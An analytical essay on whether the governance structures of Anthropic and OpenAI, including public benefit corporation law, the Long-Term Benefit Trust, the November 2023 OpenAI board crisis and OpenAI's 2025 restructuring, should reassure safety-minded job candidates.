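# Should the governance structures of Anthropic and OpenAI reassure safety-minded job candidates?

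## What a governance structure would have to do for a safety-minded employee

Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, are two of the leading developers of general-purpose AI models. Both sell access to their models and raise money from investors, and both say their mission is to make advanced AI turn out well for humanity. They have unusual legal structures meant to protect that mission. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints the directors of OpenAI's commercial company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake, elects most of Anthropic's directors.

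Many people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI and are considering a job at Anthropic or OpenAI look at the company's governance structure before deciding. They want to know whether the structure makes the company more likely to choose safety when safety costs money, and whether the answer should affect their decision to accept a job. A structure might work well and still matter less to that decision than the work the candidate would do every day.

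### Who controls an ordinary company

In an ordinary American corporation, the shareholders elect a board of directors, which hires the chief executive and can fire them. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company are both Delaware corporations, as are most large American companies. *The Delaware Way*, an explainer on the state's website, states that the board manages the company or directs those who do. Shareholders who want a product delayed can't order the delay, but they can vote for different directors. Employees, as employees, have no formal role in this structure.

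Directors owe the corporation and its shareholders fiduciary duties. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company's interests rather than their own, and the duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide. Under the business judgment rule, courts will not second-guess a decision that unconflicted directors made carefully and in good faith, even if it turned out badly. So an ordinary board can hold back a risky AI model as long as it can plausibly argue that shareholders gain in the end, for instance because a disaster would ruin the company.

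The difficulty comes when no such argument is available. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave an example in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Even if Twitter's directors had thought Elon Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum, refusing his offer would, on Gadinis's account, have breached their fiduciary duties because it was so far above their advisers' valuation.

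Directors' incentives, like the law, favor stockholders. When Anthropic introduced its trust in 2023, it pointed out that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and that companies often pay directors in stock. A director who wanted to put the public first would be relying on conscience against every formal source of pressure.

### What a public benefit corporation changes

OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), a type of for-profit company. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires a PBC's directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a specific public benefit that the company names in its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public, gives its public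 benefit as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term good.

The statute attaches no weights to the three interests and gives directors strong protection in how they balance them. A balancing decision satisfies their fiduciary duties if they were informed and disinterested, and if some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Unless the charter provides otherwise, an unconflicted director who gets the balance wrong has not acted in bad faith or breached the duty of loyalty. That matters because a Delaware company may shield its directors from personal damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty.

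This protection helps a board that wants to hold a model back. Gadinis's Twitter directors could have turned the offer down under a PBC charter. But the form doesn't require restraint, and it equally protects a board that reads the safety team's warning, considers it and releases the model anyway. Anthropic's own lawyers seem to have seen it this way. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman say the PBC form "allows" the board to pursue the wider interests, and they present the trust as the company's main innovation on top of it. Anthropic conceded that PBC status does not make directors accountable to anyone besides stockholders.

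The form looks weakest on enforcement. Members of the public cannot sue, because under the Delaware Code directors owe them no duty on account of their interest in the public benefit. Only shareholders can claim that the board failed to balance the interests it must weigh, and they generally need to hold at least 2% of the outstanding shares, alone or together. At a company worth $1.75 trillion, roughly Anthropic's size at its stock-market debut in November 2026, that comes to $35 billion in stock, which hardly anyone could assemble for a lawsuit about safety.

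The threshold is much lower for a listed company, though. Plaintiffs need 2% of the stock or $2 million worth, whichever is less, and at this size $2 million is about one part in 875,000 of the company. A few well-paid employees could meet that threshold together, subject to the other rules on shareholder suits. So Anthropic's listing made it far easier to get such a claim into court. To win, the plaintiffs would still have to show that the directors were uninformed, conflicted or beyond the range of sound judgment.

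Disclosure does not solve this problem either. A Delaware PBC must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to stockholders. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring them, and outside certification is optional.

Shareholders can also drop PBC status altogether. A 2020 change to the Delaware statute lowered the vote needed to convert a PBC into a conventional company from two-thirds of the outstanding shares to a majority, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2020). The change also made it easier to become a PBC. A company can set a higher threshold in its charter, so the charter is worth checking.

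Musk's AI company, xAI, shows that a lab might give up its status as a benefit corporation. According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, xAI incorporated as a benefit corporation in Nevada, where the law required it to get a yearly outside assessment and publish a report on its public impact. Those requirements were stricter on paper than Delaware's. CNBC reported in August 2025, citing Nevada state records, that xAI had given up the status by May 2024.

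### Four conditions for changing an outcome

PBC status alone, then, settles little. Both companies add people who can overrule management for the mission's sake, whether as directors, trustees or members of a committee. Call them the overseers. Suppose a new model looks dangerous and its release is worth billions. For the overseers to change what happens, four conditions have to hold:

1. They learn of the conflict in time.
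2. They are willing to act.
3. They still hold the legal power to act.
4. They can make the decision hold.

Overseers can find it hard to learn of the conflict because they get most of their information from the managers they oversee. Delaware law expects directors to read what management gives them critically, but that doesn't help if the chief executive never passes a warning on to them.

The most useful source on overseers' willingness to act is Fried and Reiter (2026), *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, a Harvard Law School paper on both companies. A company can reward directors for profit because profit is measurable, but benefit to humanity is too open-ended to be a basis for overseers' pay. Investors, business partners, founders and employees who hold stock also tend to favour release. The standard criticism, which Fried and Reiter partly share, is that overseers in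 this position will do too little. A candidate who joins for safety reasons but takes a large part of their pay in stock would have the same financial incentive to favour release.

Overseers can lose their legal power through an amended charter, a shareholder vote or their own replacement. Company documents describe legal power better than the other conditions, so it tends to get most of the attention.

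The structure would also have to make the board's decisions hold. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who could override it to protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021 those directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's licence. They knew about the issue, were willing to act, and had at least an arguable legal right to do so. Unilever lost billions in market value in the fight that followed, and in 2022 it gave the licensee everything it needed to keep selling permanently in Israel and the territories Israel controls. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then had to take him back.

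The structure would also have to ensure that the company can afford to pause. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, asks who can make an AI company miss its revenue target, and proposes that boards check for authority to pause, funds to sustain the pause, and consequences for managers who bypass it. He suggests that, before the board approves a launch, the finance chief model a 90-day delay, including which computing bills would continue, what customers would be owed, and what would happen to cash and pay. A legal right to pause will not be worth much if the delay would cause a financial crisis.

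To take invented numbers, suppose the overseers have an 80% chance of learning of a problem in time. If they do, there is a 50% chance that they are willing to act. If they are willing, there is a 90% chance that they still have the power to act, and if they have it, a 40% chance that their decision holds. Multiplied together, these chances mean the structure would change the outcome about 14% of the time, even though none of them looks hopeless alone.

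| Condition | Illustrative chance | Overall chance if this one rises by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Learn in time | 0.8 | 16.2% |
| Willing to act | 0.5 | 17.3% |
| Still hold the power | 0.9 | 16.0% |
| Make it hold | 0.4 | 18.0% |

Improving a condition's chance by a given amount raises the total most when that condition is the least likely to be met, and that condition also has the most room to improve. Doubling the chance that the decision holds, from 0.4 to 0.8, raises the total to about 29%, while making the legal power certain would add less than two points. The total can't exceed the chance of the least likely condition, so even if the other three were certain, it would be only 40%. A candidate who is impressed by the powers in the charter after reading it closely may have studied a condition that was already likely to be met.

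The arithmetic leaves some things out. Overseers who expect to lose may never try, so a low chance that their decision would hold also makes them less willing to act. But managers who expect a veto may drop a bad plan early, and then the structure has worked without anyone seeing it. The 14% is also only the chance that the overseers get their way, and they might be wrong about what is safe. Even if they are right, Fried and Reiter expect competitors without such overseers to rush into whatever business a restrained lab gives up, so overseers at one or two firms would do society little good. That last point seems too strong to me, because a lab that declines to release a uniquely dangerous model has at least delayed it. But competition does limit how much a candidate should hope for from one company's structure.

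### What career advisers make of it

The best-known published advice gives governance much lower priority than the role itself. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on high-impact careers, says that safety research, information security and work on a lab's safety policies can reduce risk even at a company that increases risk overall. The great majority of jobs, from building more powerful models to marketing and fundraising, mainly help the company succeed and speed up AI. 80,000 Hours advises against taking those jobs unless the candidate trusts "the leadership and structures" enough to be enthusiastic about the company's success.

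How much governance should matter to a candidate depends on the job. Securing a model against theft is probably good whoever runs the lab. A communications job is only about as good as the company's overall direction, so it matters a great deal who can change that direction.

80,000 Hours' advice gives more space to whether a job speeds up AI than to a company's legal structure. It considers avoiding work whose primary effect is acceleration a reasonable rule of thumb, though it allows exceptions, and it rejects the excuse that someone else would do the job anyway. It recommends judging companies by costly signs of commitment, such as large expenditures, over statements and staff opinion. It also tells people to stay financially and psychologically ready to quit. It considers a safety team's resources too, citing the senior safety staff who left OpenAI in 2024, reportedly without the computing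 power the company had publicly promised their work, a shortfall an applicant could not have predicted from any charter provision.

The organisation substantially revised this advice in August 2024. 80,000 Hours and Koehler (2024) explained that events since the first version had made them more concerned about working at these companies. One was the November 2023 crisis, which they thought cast doubt on whether OpenAI's leadership or structure would reliably put safety first. The revision predates OpenAI's restructuring and Anthropic's listing, so its comparisons between the labs are old, though its ordering of considerations has aged better. 80,000 Hours discloses that a cofounder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president.

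Others think the choice between labs barely matters. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that no lab has a workable approach to aligning AI smarter than humans, and that one more researcher would not much improve the odds. If that is right, joining either company is a mistake and there is no reason to compare their charters. But the argument doesn't help someone who has considered it and still intends to join one of them.

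A milder version holds that structure matters much less than the role, the team and the people in charge. This is surely right for most day-to-day work. Anthropic never expected its trustees to intervene in everyday decisions and designed the trust with "extreme events" in mind. Staff can also influence the company without going through the board. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* credits current OpenAI employees with winning clarifications and commitments from the company by raising concerns about its political activities.

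But a few decisions may carry most of the risk, and those decisions put good leadership under the greatest strain. Leaders also leave. Interviewed for Gioino's (2026) *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, Fried argued that a governance arrangement has to work for the long term, with successors "who are not as congenial" as the people there now. I find no good answer to this from those who would judge a lab by its current chief executive alone.

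A governance structure built for rare events has almost no track record, and years without a crisis are weak evidence that it would work in one. Fried raised this caveat about Anthropic in June 2026, when its trust had not yet faced a serious conflict. OpenAI's board, by contrast, had faced one in November 2023.

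## How OpenAI's nonprofit board failed to make its decision hold in 2023

Before November 2023, a recruit who looked into OpenAI's governance would have found some unusually strong terms. OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015 and set up a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, in March 2019 because it expected to need billions of dollars for computing power. OpenAI (2019) said that the nonprofit's board would control the new company, whose primary fiduciary obligation was to advance the OpenAI Charter. The Charter is a statement of principles for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the work people do. All investors and employees signed agreements that this obligation came first, even if it cost them their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might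 conflict with the mission.

Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance its mission against shareholders' interests, whereas OpenAI's directors had to put the mission first. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's later restructuring, quotes an operating agreement that gives the duty to the mission "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit".

The capped-profit structure limited the first investors' returns to 100 times what they put in. As TechCrunch pointed out at the time, someone who invested $10 million would reach the cap only after earning $1 billion. If the stake earned $1.5 billion, the nonprofit would get the last $500 million. Below the cap, investors gained from each extra dollar just as they would in any other company, so the cap probably did very little to make them patient about a delayed product.

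Later investors negotiated their own limits. According to a forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, Altman said in 2021 that the multiple was in "single digits now". Microsoft's terms became public in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission went to trial. Luciano-Adams (2026) reported in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* that Microsoft's target return was $92 billion on $13 billion invested, or about seven times. From 2025 the target would grow by 20% a year, enough to double it in under four years. David Schizer, a nonprofit law expert whom Musk's side paid to testify, said OpenAI had to make $275 billion to meet everyone's targets, of which the nonprofit's own share was about 2%. The nonprofit would get the rest of the profits only after those targets were met, and each annual increase made that take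 longer.

Altman himself pointed to the board as the safeguard in June 2023, saying, "The board can fire me, I think that's important." *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* (Guest and Meaker, 2023) quotes the remark after the board had tried to remove him.

### Five days in November

OpenAI's board had six members that month. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at the company. The other three were independent: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Georgetown University researcher Helen Toner.

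On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three independent directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board. The public reason OpenAI (2023) gave was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered the board's work. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman was meant to stay on as an employee, but he quit.

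By Saturday, Microsoft's lawyers were drafting papers for a new company to hire OpenAI's staff, according to internal documents released at the trial. The same day, Reuters' *OpenAI's $86 billion share sale in jeopardy after Altman firing* (2023) relayed a report that a planned sale of employee shares at an $86 billion valuation was in doubt. That weekend the directors also held a call with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever testified in October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, posted online) that he had opposed the idea, that he remembered the other directors as much more supportive, and that the talks ended almost at once because of practical obstacles.

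On Sunday Microsoft committed to hiring Altman, Brockman and any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them. The board refused to reinstate Altman and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees (97%) had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and took Altman back, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever signed it three days after voting for the dismissal. Investors were looking into legal action. Even Shear threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence of wrongdoing, according to the newsletter article *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

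Late on 21 November, California time, the board gave in and Altman returned as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. Microsoft got a non-voting observer seat. Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the share sale was soon going ahead again, with investors due to buy up to $1 billion of stock. Altman told staff "We didn't lose a single employee" in a message that OpenAI published.

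### Was it about safety?

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings, which drew on dozens of interviews and more than 30,000 documents. WilmerHale concluded that the board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". According to WilmerHale, they had moved fast, without warning key stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond.

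Some caution is warranted because OpenAI released only this summary, and both members of the committee overseeing the review, Taylor and Summers, owed their seats to the deal that brought Altman back. But the summary also confirms that the old board stated its reasons accurately, which one would not expect from a whitewash.

The directors' accounts mostly fit that explanation. Newsday reported that Toner testified to "a pattern of behavior" with no single cause. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, quotes her as saying the decision was about the board's ability to "effectively supervise the company". Sutskever went further. He had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo whose first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and he wanted Altman dismissed.

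Sutskever's evidence was weaker than the length of his memo suggests. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and he didn't check her stories with the other people involved. One allegation was that Altman had misled colleagues about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed a safety review. Sutskever said in 2025 that he had thought he knew what happened, but only had second-hand knowledge. But Murati stood by her general complaint at the 2026 trial, saying Altman told different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). No court has settled who was right. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that the jury found Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the merits.

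Trust and safety are hard to separate here, because directors who can't believe what the chief executive tells them about safety reviews can't oversee safety either. Still, in none of these accounts was the board trying to stop a particular dangerous model. The crisis is therefore good evidence about whether OpenAI's board could replace its chief executive, but much weaker evidence about what those directors would have done with a risky and profitable release.

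### Which conditions failed

The first of the four conditions, learning of the problem in time, was poorly met long before the crisis. In *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, Robertson and Lopatto (2026) reported from the trial that Toner found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter and wasn't surprised. McCauley testified that the structure had depended on management to keep the board informed, and that the directors came to doubt what Altman told them. They got Sutskever's memo only because he, a senior insider, decided to go to them. He sent it as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would otherwise "find a way to make them disappear", meaning the discussions about removing Altman.

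Luck also had a lot to do with the directors' willingness to act. Sutskever had considered replacing Altman for at least a year and had waited until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". That happened when several directors left in quick succession, for unrelated reasons as far as he could remember. If a slightly different set of directors had left, the board might never have voted to remove Altman.

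The board clearly had the legal power to fire Sam Altman. Investors talked about suing, but the directors kept their seats until they agreed to give them up. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on existential risk, said afterwards, "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad." The directors did fire him, but they couldn't keep him from returning as CEO.

Toner says Microsoft's job offer "changed the calculus" by making the staff's threat to leave far more credible and giving Altman more leverage to demand his job back. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, denied demanding Altman's reinstatement. He testified that OpenAI's staff were already planning to leave and that he wanted to help the board regain control of them. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that he also acknowledged offering up to $29 billion to bring Altman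 and others to Microsoft. That was about a third of OpenAI's valuation at the time.

Whatever Nadella intended, the offer took away the board's last resort, which was to close the company. Sutskever remembered a meeting at which the executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent. Her answer shocked people, but the 2019 documents do put the mission above the company's profits, and closing a lab could sometimes be the safe choice. After the offer, though, closing OpenAI would not have stopped its work, because the same researchers could have carried on at Microsoft with no nonprofit above them.

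Better execution might have saved the board's decision, though I don't think that's likely. Sutskever called the process rushed and the board inexperienced, and said he hadn't expected the employees to feel strongly either way. Nadella called it "amateur city". The board would surely have done better if it had collected first-hand evidence, lined up a willing successor and explained itself to staff. But the directors kept their preparations secret because preparing openly would have given Altman time to organise. And Microsoft's interest in keeping the team together didn't depend on how well the board argued its case.

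The defeat also affected who would oversee OpenAI next. Nadella acknowledged vetoing some proposed directors and approving others, although Taylor testified that the outgoing board technically made the appointments. Nadella had suggested mostly general business leaders, and said of them, "I didn't think the challenge was safety."

### The employees' part in it

*Developments in the Law*, a Harvard Law Review survey, credits Altman's reinstatement to Microsoft and an "irreplaceable labor force", and the sequence of events supports that reading. The employees had no formal vote, but they could in effect veto the board's decision because the company was worth little without them and another employer was ready to hire them. Their signed agreements put the mission ahead of their equity, but couldn't oblige them to keep working for a board they had lost faith in.

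Money must have played some part. Sacra's *OpenAI governance by force* estimates that an engineer with two years at the company had about $8 million of profit units available to sell at the $86 billion valuation. Not everyone could have sold that much that winter, because the sale was for about $1 billion, and $8 million for each of 770 people would come to over $6 billion. But even an equal split of the sale would have given each employee about $1.3 million, and OpenAI's collapse would have put all of it at risk.

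It would be unfair to blame the letter on greed, though. The signatories told the directors that they were "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" (quoted in SBS's *OpenAI is in crisis*), which was a reasonable view given what staff knew that weekend. Some safety staff agreed, including Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's main alignment team and publicly called for the board to resign. Sutskever, who put his stake at about $7 billion in 2026, swore that he hadn't been worried about losing his equity. Nobody can say how many of the 747 signatories would have left, because the board gave in before finding out.

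From the first day, a new employee has a salary, colleagues and stock that make it harder to side with a board against management. But if enough researchers would leave over a reckless release, a board trying to stop it could use the threat of their resignations. Anthropic has also given its employees' shares a formal vote. In the one case on record, however, the staff sided with the chief executive. Only 23 people didn't sign the letter, which gives candidates reason to doubt that they would be among the exceptions.

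### What safety researchers concluded

Safety researchers left OpenAI over the year after November 2023, rather than in protest that month. Most who gave reasons talked more about leadership and priorities than about the board.

In July 2023 OpenAI promised Leike's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI smarter than humans, 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. Because OpenAI was growing fast, that amount would soon be a small part of its total. Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote on X on 17 May that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had at times been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team never received what OpenAI had promised. Leike joined Anthropic before the end of May.

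Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and forecasting, left in April 2024. He told Vox in May that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI". William Saunders, a member of the Superalignment team, had resigned in February. In July he said he hadn't wanted to end up working for "the Titanic of AI", and in September he told a US Senate subcommittee that he had lost faith that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about AGI on its own.

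Rosie Campbell came closest to citing governance. She worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that she testified in 2026 that the directors who arrived after the crisis lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. But she stayed for another year, leaving in late 2024 after OpenAI dissolved her team and she could see no other role there for the work she wanted to do. Miles Brundage, who had led the team, left in October 2024, mainly to research and publish more freely. He said that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI.

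The best-known count of departures comes from Kokotajlo, who told Fortune in August 2024 that OpenAI had had about 30 people working on AGI safety and that about 16, slightly more than half, remained. He described people "individually giving up" rather than leaving together. This is one former employee's estimate, and it depends on whose work counts as AGI safety. People who stay seldom publish their reasons, so the public record overrepresents those who were unhappy.

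Some who left didn't blame OpenAI. John Schulman, a co-founder, moved to Anthropic in August 2024 to concentrate on alignment, and said he wasn't leaving because of a lack of support for that research at OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he left in May 2024 because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better. In 2026 he said that "the mission of OpenAI is larger than the structure," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). That is almost the opposite of the view that brought many safety-minded people to OpenAI. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, returned in September 2026 to join the OpenAI Foundation's board, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

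Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements also limited what outsiders heard. Vox reported that month that the company asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. The agreement also forbade signers to mention that it existed. Kokotajlo refused to sign, expecting to give up about 85% of his family's net worth. Altman said he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents containing such terms with his signature on them. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises, and Kokotajlo kept his equity. This was arguably more useful for a candidate to learn than anything in the charter, because it meant that former employees' silence had not been evidence that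 they were content. A candidate can check for such terms by asking to see the exit agreement before accepting an offer.

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter calling for a right to warn about advanced AI. Kokotajlo and Saunders signed it, and four people still at OpenAI signed anonymously. The signatories asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to retaliate against employees who go public after other channels have failed. They also wanted an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent body. OpenAI had set up an anonymous hotline for staff in March, but a company hotline does not reach a regulator. The signatories wrote that the companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and they did not believe that "bespoke structures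 of corporate governance" were enough to change this.

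## What OpenAI's restructuring kept, dropped and added

In December 2024, a year after Altman's return, OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) quotes the plan, under which a public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would do charitable work in health care, education and science, and would have no more say in the company than any other minority shareholder.

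The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have blocked OpenAI's restructuring. They supervise charities on the public's behalf, and OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with assets in California. Delaware's Kathy Jennings opened a review in October 2024 and coordinated it with California's Rob Bonta.

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees opposed the plan in a brief filed in Musk's lawsuit, arguing that the nonprofit's control was essential to the mission. Former employees also signed Not For Private Gain's open letter that month, which asked the attorneys general to keep the nonprofit in charge. A separate group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta, and OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused them of "serious misconceptions".

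OpenAI had already changed course by the time it sent that response, announcing on 5 May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control of the new company. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), this followed "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, after the two attorneys general had obtained 20 concessions and agreed not to object. State officials, rather than the nonprofit's own directors, seem to have preserved its control of the company, which gives reason to doubt that those directors would fight hard for it alone.

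| | Before | December 2024 plan | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | In all decisions | No | In safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the business | A minority shareholder's vote | Appoints directors, approves safety and security decisions |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Caps not mentioned | Uncapped |
| Nonprofit's stake | About 2%, plus all profit above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26%, about $130 billion, plus a warrant |
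| AGI technology | Reserved for the nonprofit to govern | Not mentioned | No special control |

### What the Foundation controls

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds a special class of shares that lets it choose the commercial company's directors. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, also requires the company to get the Foundation's written approval before it changes its stated mission, sells itself, or (with some exceptions) issues new stock whose holders can vote on directors.

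The memorandum gives the Foundation "sole" power to appoint directors, but doesn't describe its power to remove them as "sole". Shareholders can also remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. Not For Private Gain warns that investors could use this against directors who care too much about the mission. That would be hard, because if the Foundation voted its 26% against a removal, about 90% of the other shares would have to be in favour. The Foundation would also choose the replacement.

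On safety and security issues, the commercial company's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. This is much stricter than ordinary PBC law, which would have them balance the two. But OpenAI hasn't publicly explained what it counts as a safety or security issue. Lobbying probably falls outside the rule, and fundraising and many decisions about how fast to grow may too. This matters to someone considering a policy or communications job at OpenAI, because the old structure put the mission first in those decisions as well.

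The Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board can require safeguards, including halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The memorandum also gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. Most of these powers predate the restructuring. Before the Paris AI summit in February 2025, OpenAI had already told governments that the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved (OpenAI, 2025). The restructuring turned an internal arrangement into a promise to state officials, whom OpenAI must notify before any material change to the committee's authority.

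Management still makes the ordinary release decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for handling severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards and OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them. Stokel-Walker reports that the chief executive or a delegate then decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The committee seems to look at models first, since its chair, Kolter, has testified about a "final review". Whether a release can go ahead if the committee says nothing presumably depends on its contract with the company and a September 2024 board resolution, neither of which OpenAI has published.

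The restructuring also ended the profit caps. OpenAI's *Our structure* says that the Foundation, Microsoft (with about 27%) and all other shareholders now own ordinary stock that rises in value in proportion to the company's. Whether the public came out ahead depends on how large OpenAI becomes. A 26% stake is worth more than a 2% stake in most futures, but if AGI made the company as rich as its founders once imagined, the nonprofit would have collected nearly everything above the caps under the old structure. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, which probably diluted the Foundation's stake to about 22%, worth roughly $190 billion.

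The warrant gives the Foundation more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the committee towards speed. The warrant seems less worrying than the stake itself, since a disaster caused by a rushed release could easily make the warrant worthless before the 15 years are up. The Foundation's charitable budget depends on OpenAI's share price with or without the warrant.

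### What the attorneys general can enforce

Members of the public can't sue a PBC for neglecting its mission. The attorneys general can act on the public's behalf because they supervise the nonprofit and OpenAI made its commitments to them. California can take disputes over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI can't end the memorandum without the state's consent. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a change of mission or the loss of its power to appoint directors. Foundation directors must be available to meet California's officials twice a year and senior company staff every quarter. The company must also publish an annual report on its progress towards the mission.

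These rights protect the structure more than they protect any particular safety decision. The 21 days give a state time to go to court, but not a veto. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could, in principle, also intervene if the committee allowed a dangerous model to be released for commercial reasons. In practice, they would have to learn of the danger and then show why part-time directors had not acted, quite possibly after the release. Not For Private Gain therefore recommends that the committee record its reasons whenever it makes an important decision.

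State backing might still have helped in a crisis like the one in 2023. Jennings has said her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom". A court order can keep directors on the board and enforce a contract, but it can't stop researchers from moving to another company.

### Better than the plan, weaker than before

On the day the restructuring was completed, OpenAI (2025) called the result "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". The campaigners mostly accept that they won something. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with the campaign's Tyler Whitmer, credits the attorneys general with forcing a structure in which the mission legally takes priority over profit on safety questions. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, also considers the settlement stronger than the earlier proposals.

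But the Foundation lost a lot of the power it had before the restructuring. It used to manage the whole business and could put the mission first in any decision. It also lost the right to govern AGI. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology used to exclude AGI, so the nonprofit could have chosen not to sell AGI at all, but the licence no longer has that exclusion. The Charter still commits OpenAI to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that gets close to AGI first, but this commitment isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation, so it probably doesn't bind the company.

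In November 2025, Not For Private Gain concluded that OpenAI's restructuring "plainly does not advance its charitable mission" but substantially improved on the first plan. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, co-signed the statement. Both judgements look right. How much the loss of the board's old powers matters depends on how useful they were, and the board still failed to keep Altman out in November 2023, when it held all of them. A narrower power to delay one model could be more useful than a broad power that directors are afraid to use, because delaying a model doesn't require staff to choose between the board and their chief executive.

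### The people who would have to act

The Foundation had ten directors in early September 2026, and nine of them also sat on the commercial company's board. OpenAI says it wanted "to avoid fragmented governance". Because of this overlap, the Foundation's power to replace the commercial directors is mostly a power of nine people to replace themselves. Those nine are also expected to disregard stockholders' interests on any issue that counts as safety, but to consider them on other issues. The memorandum addresses this difficulty with annual training. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes the Foundation's directors as people "who largely defer to Altman".

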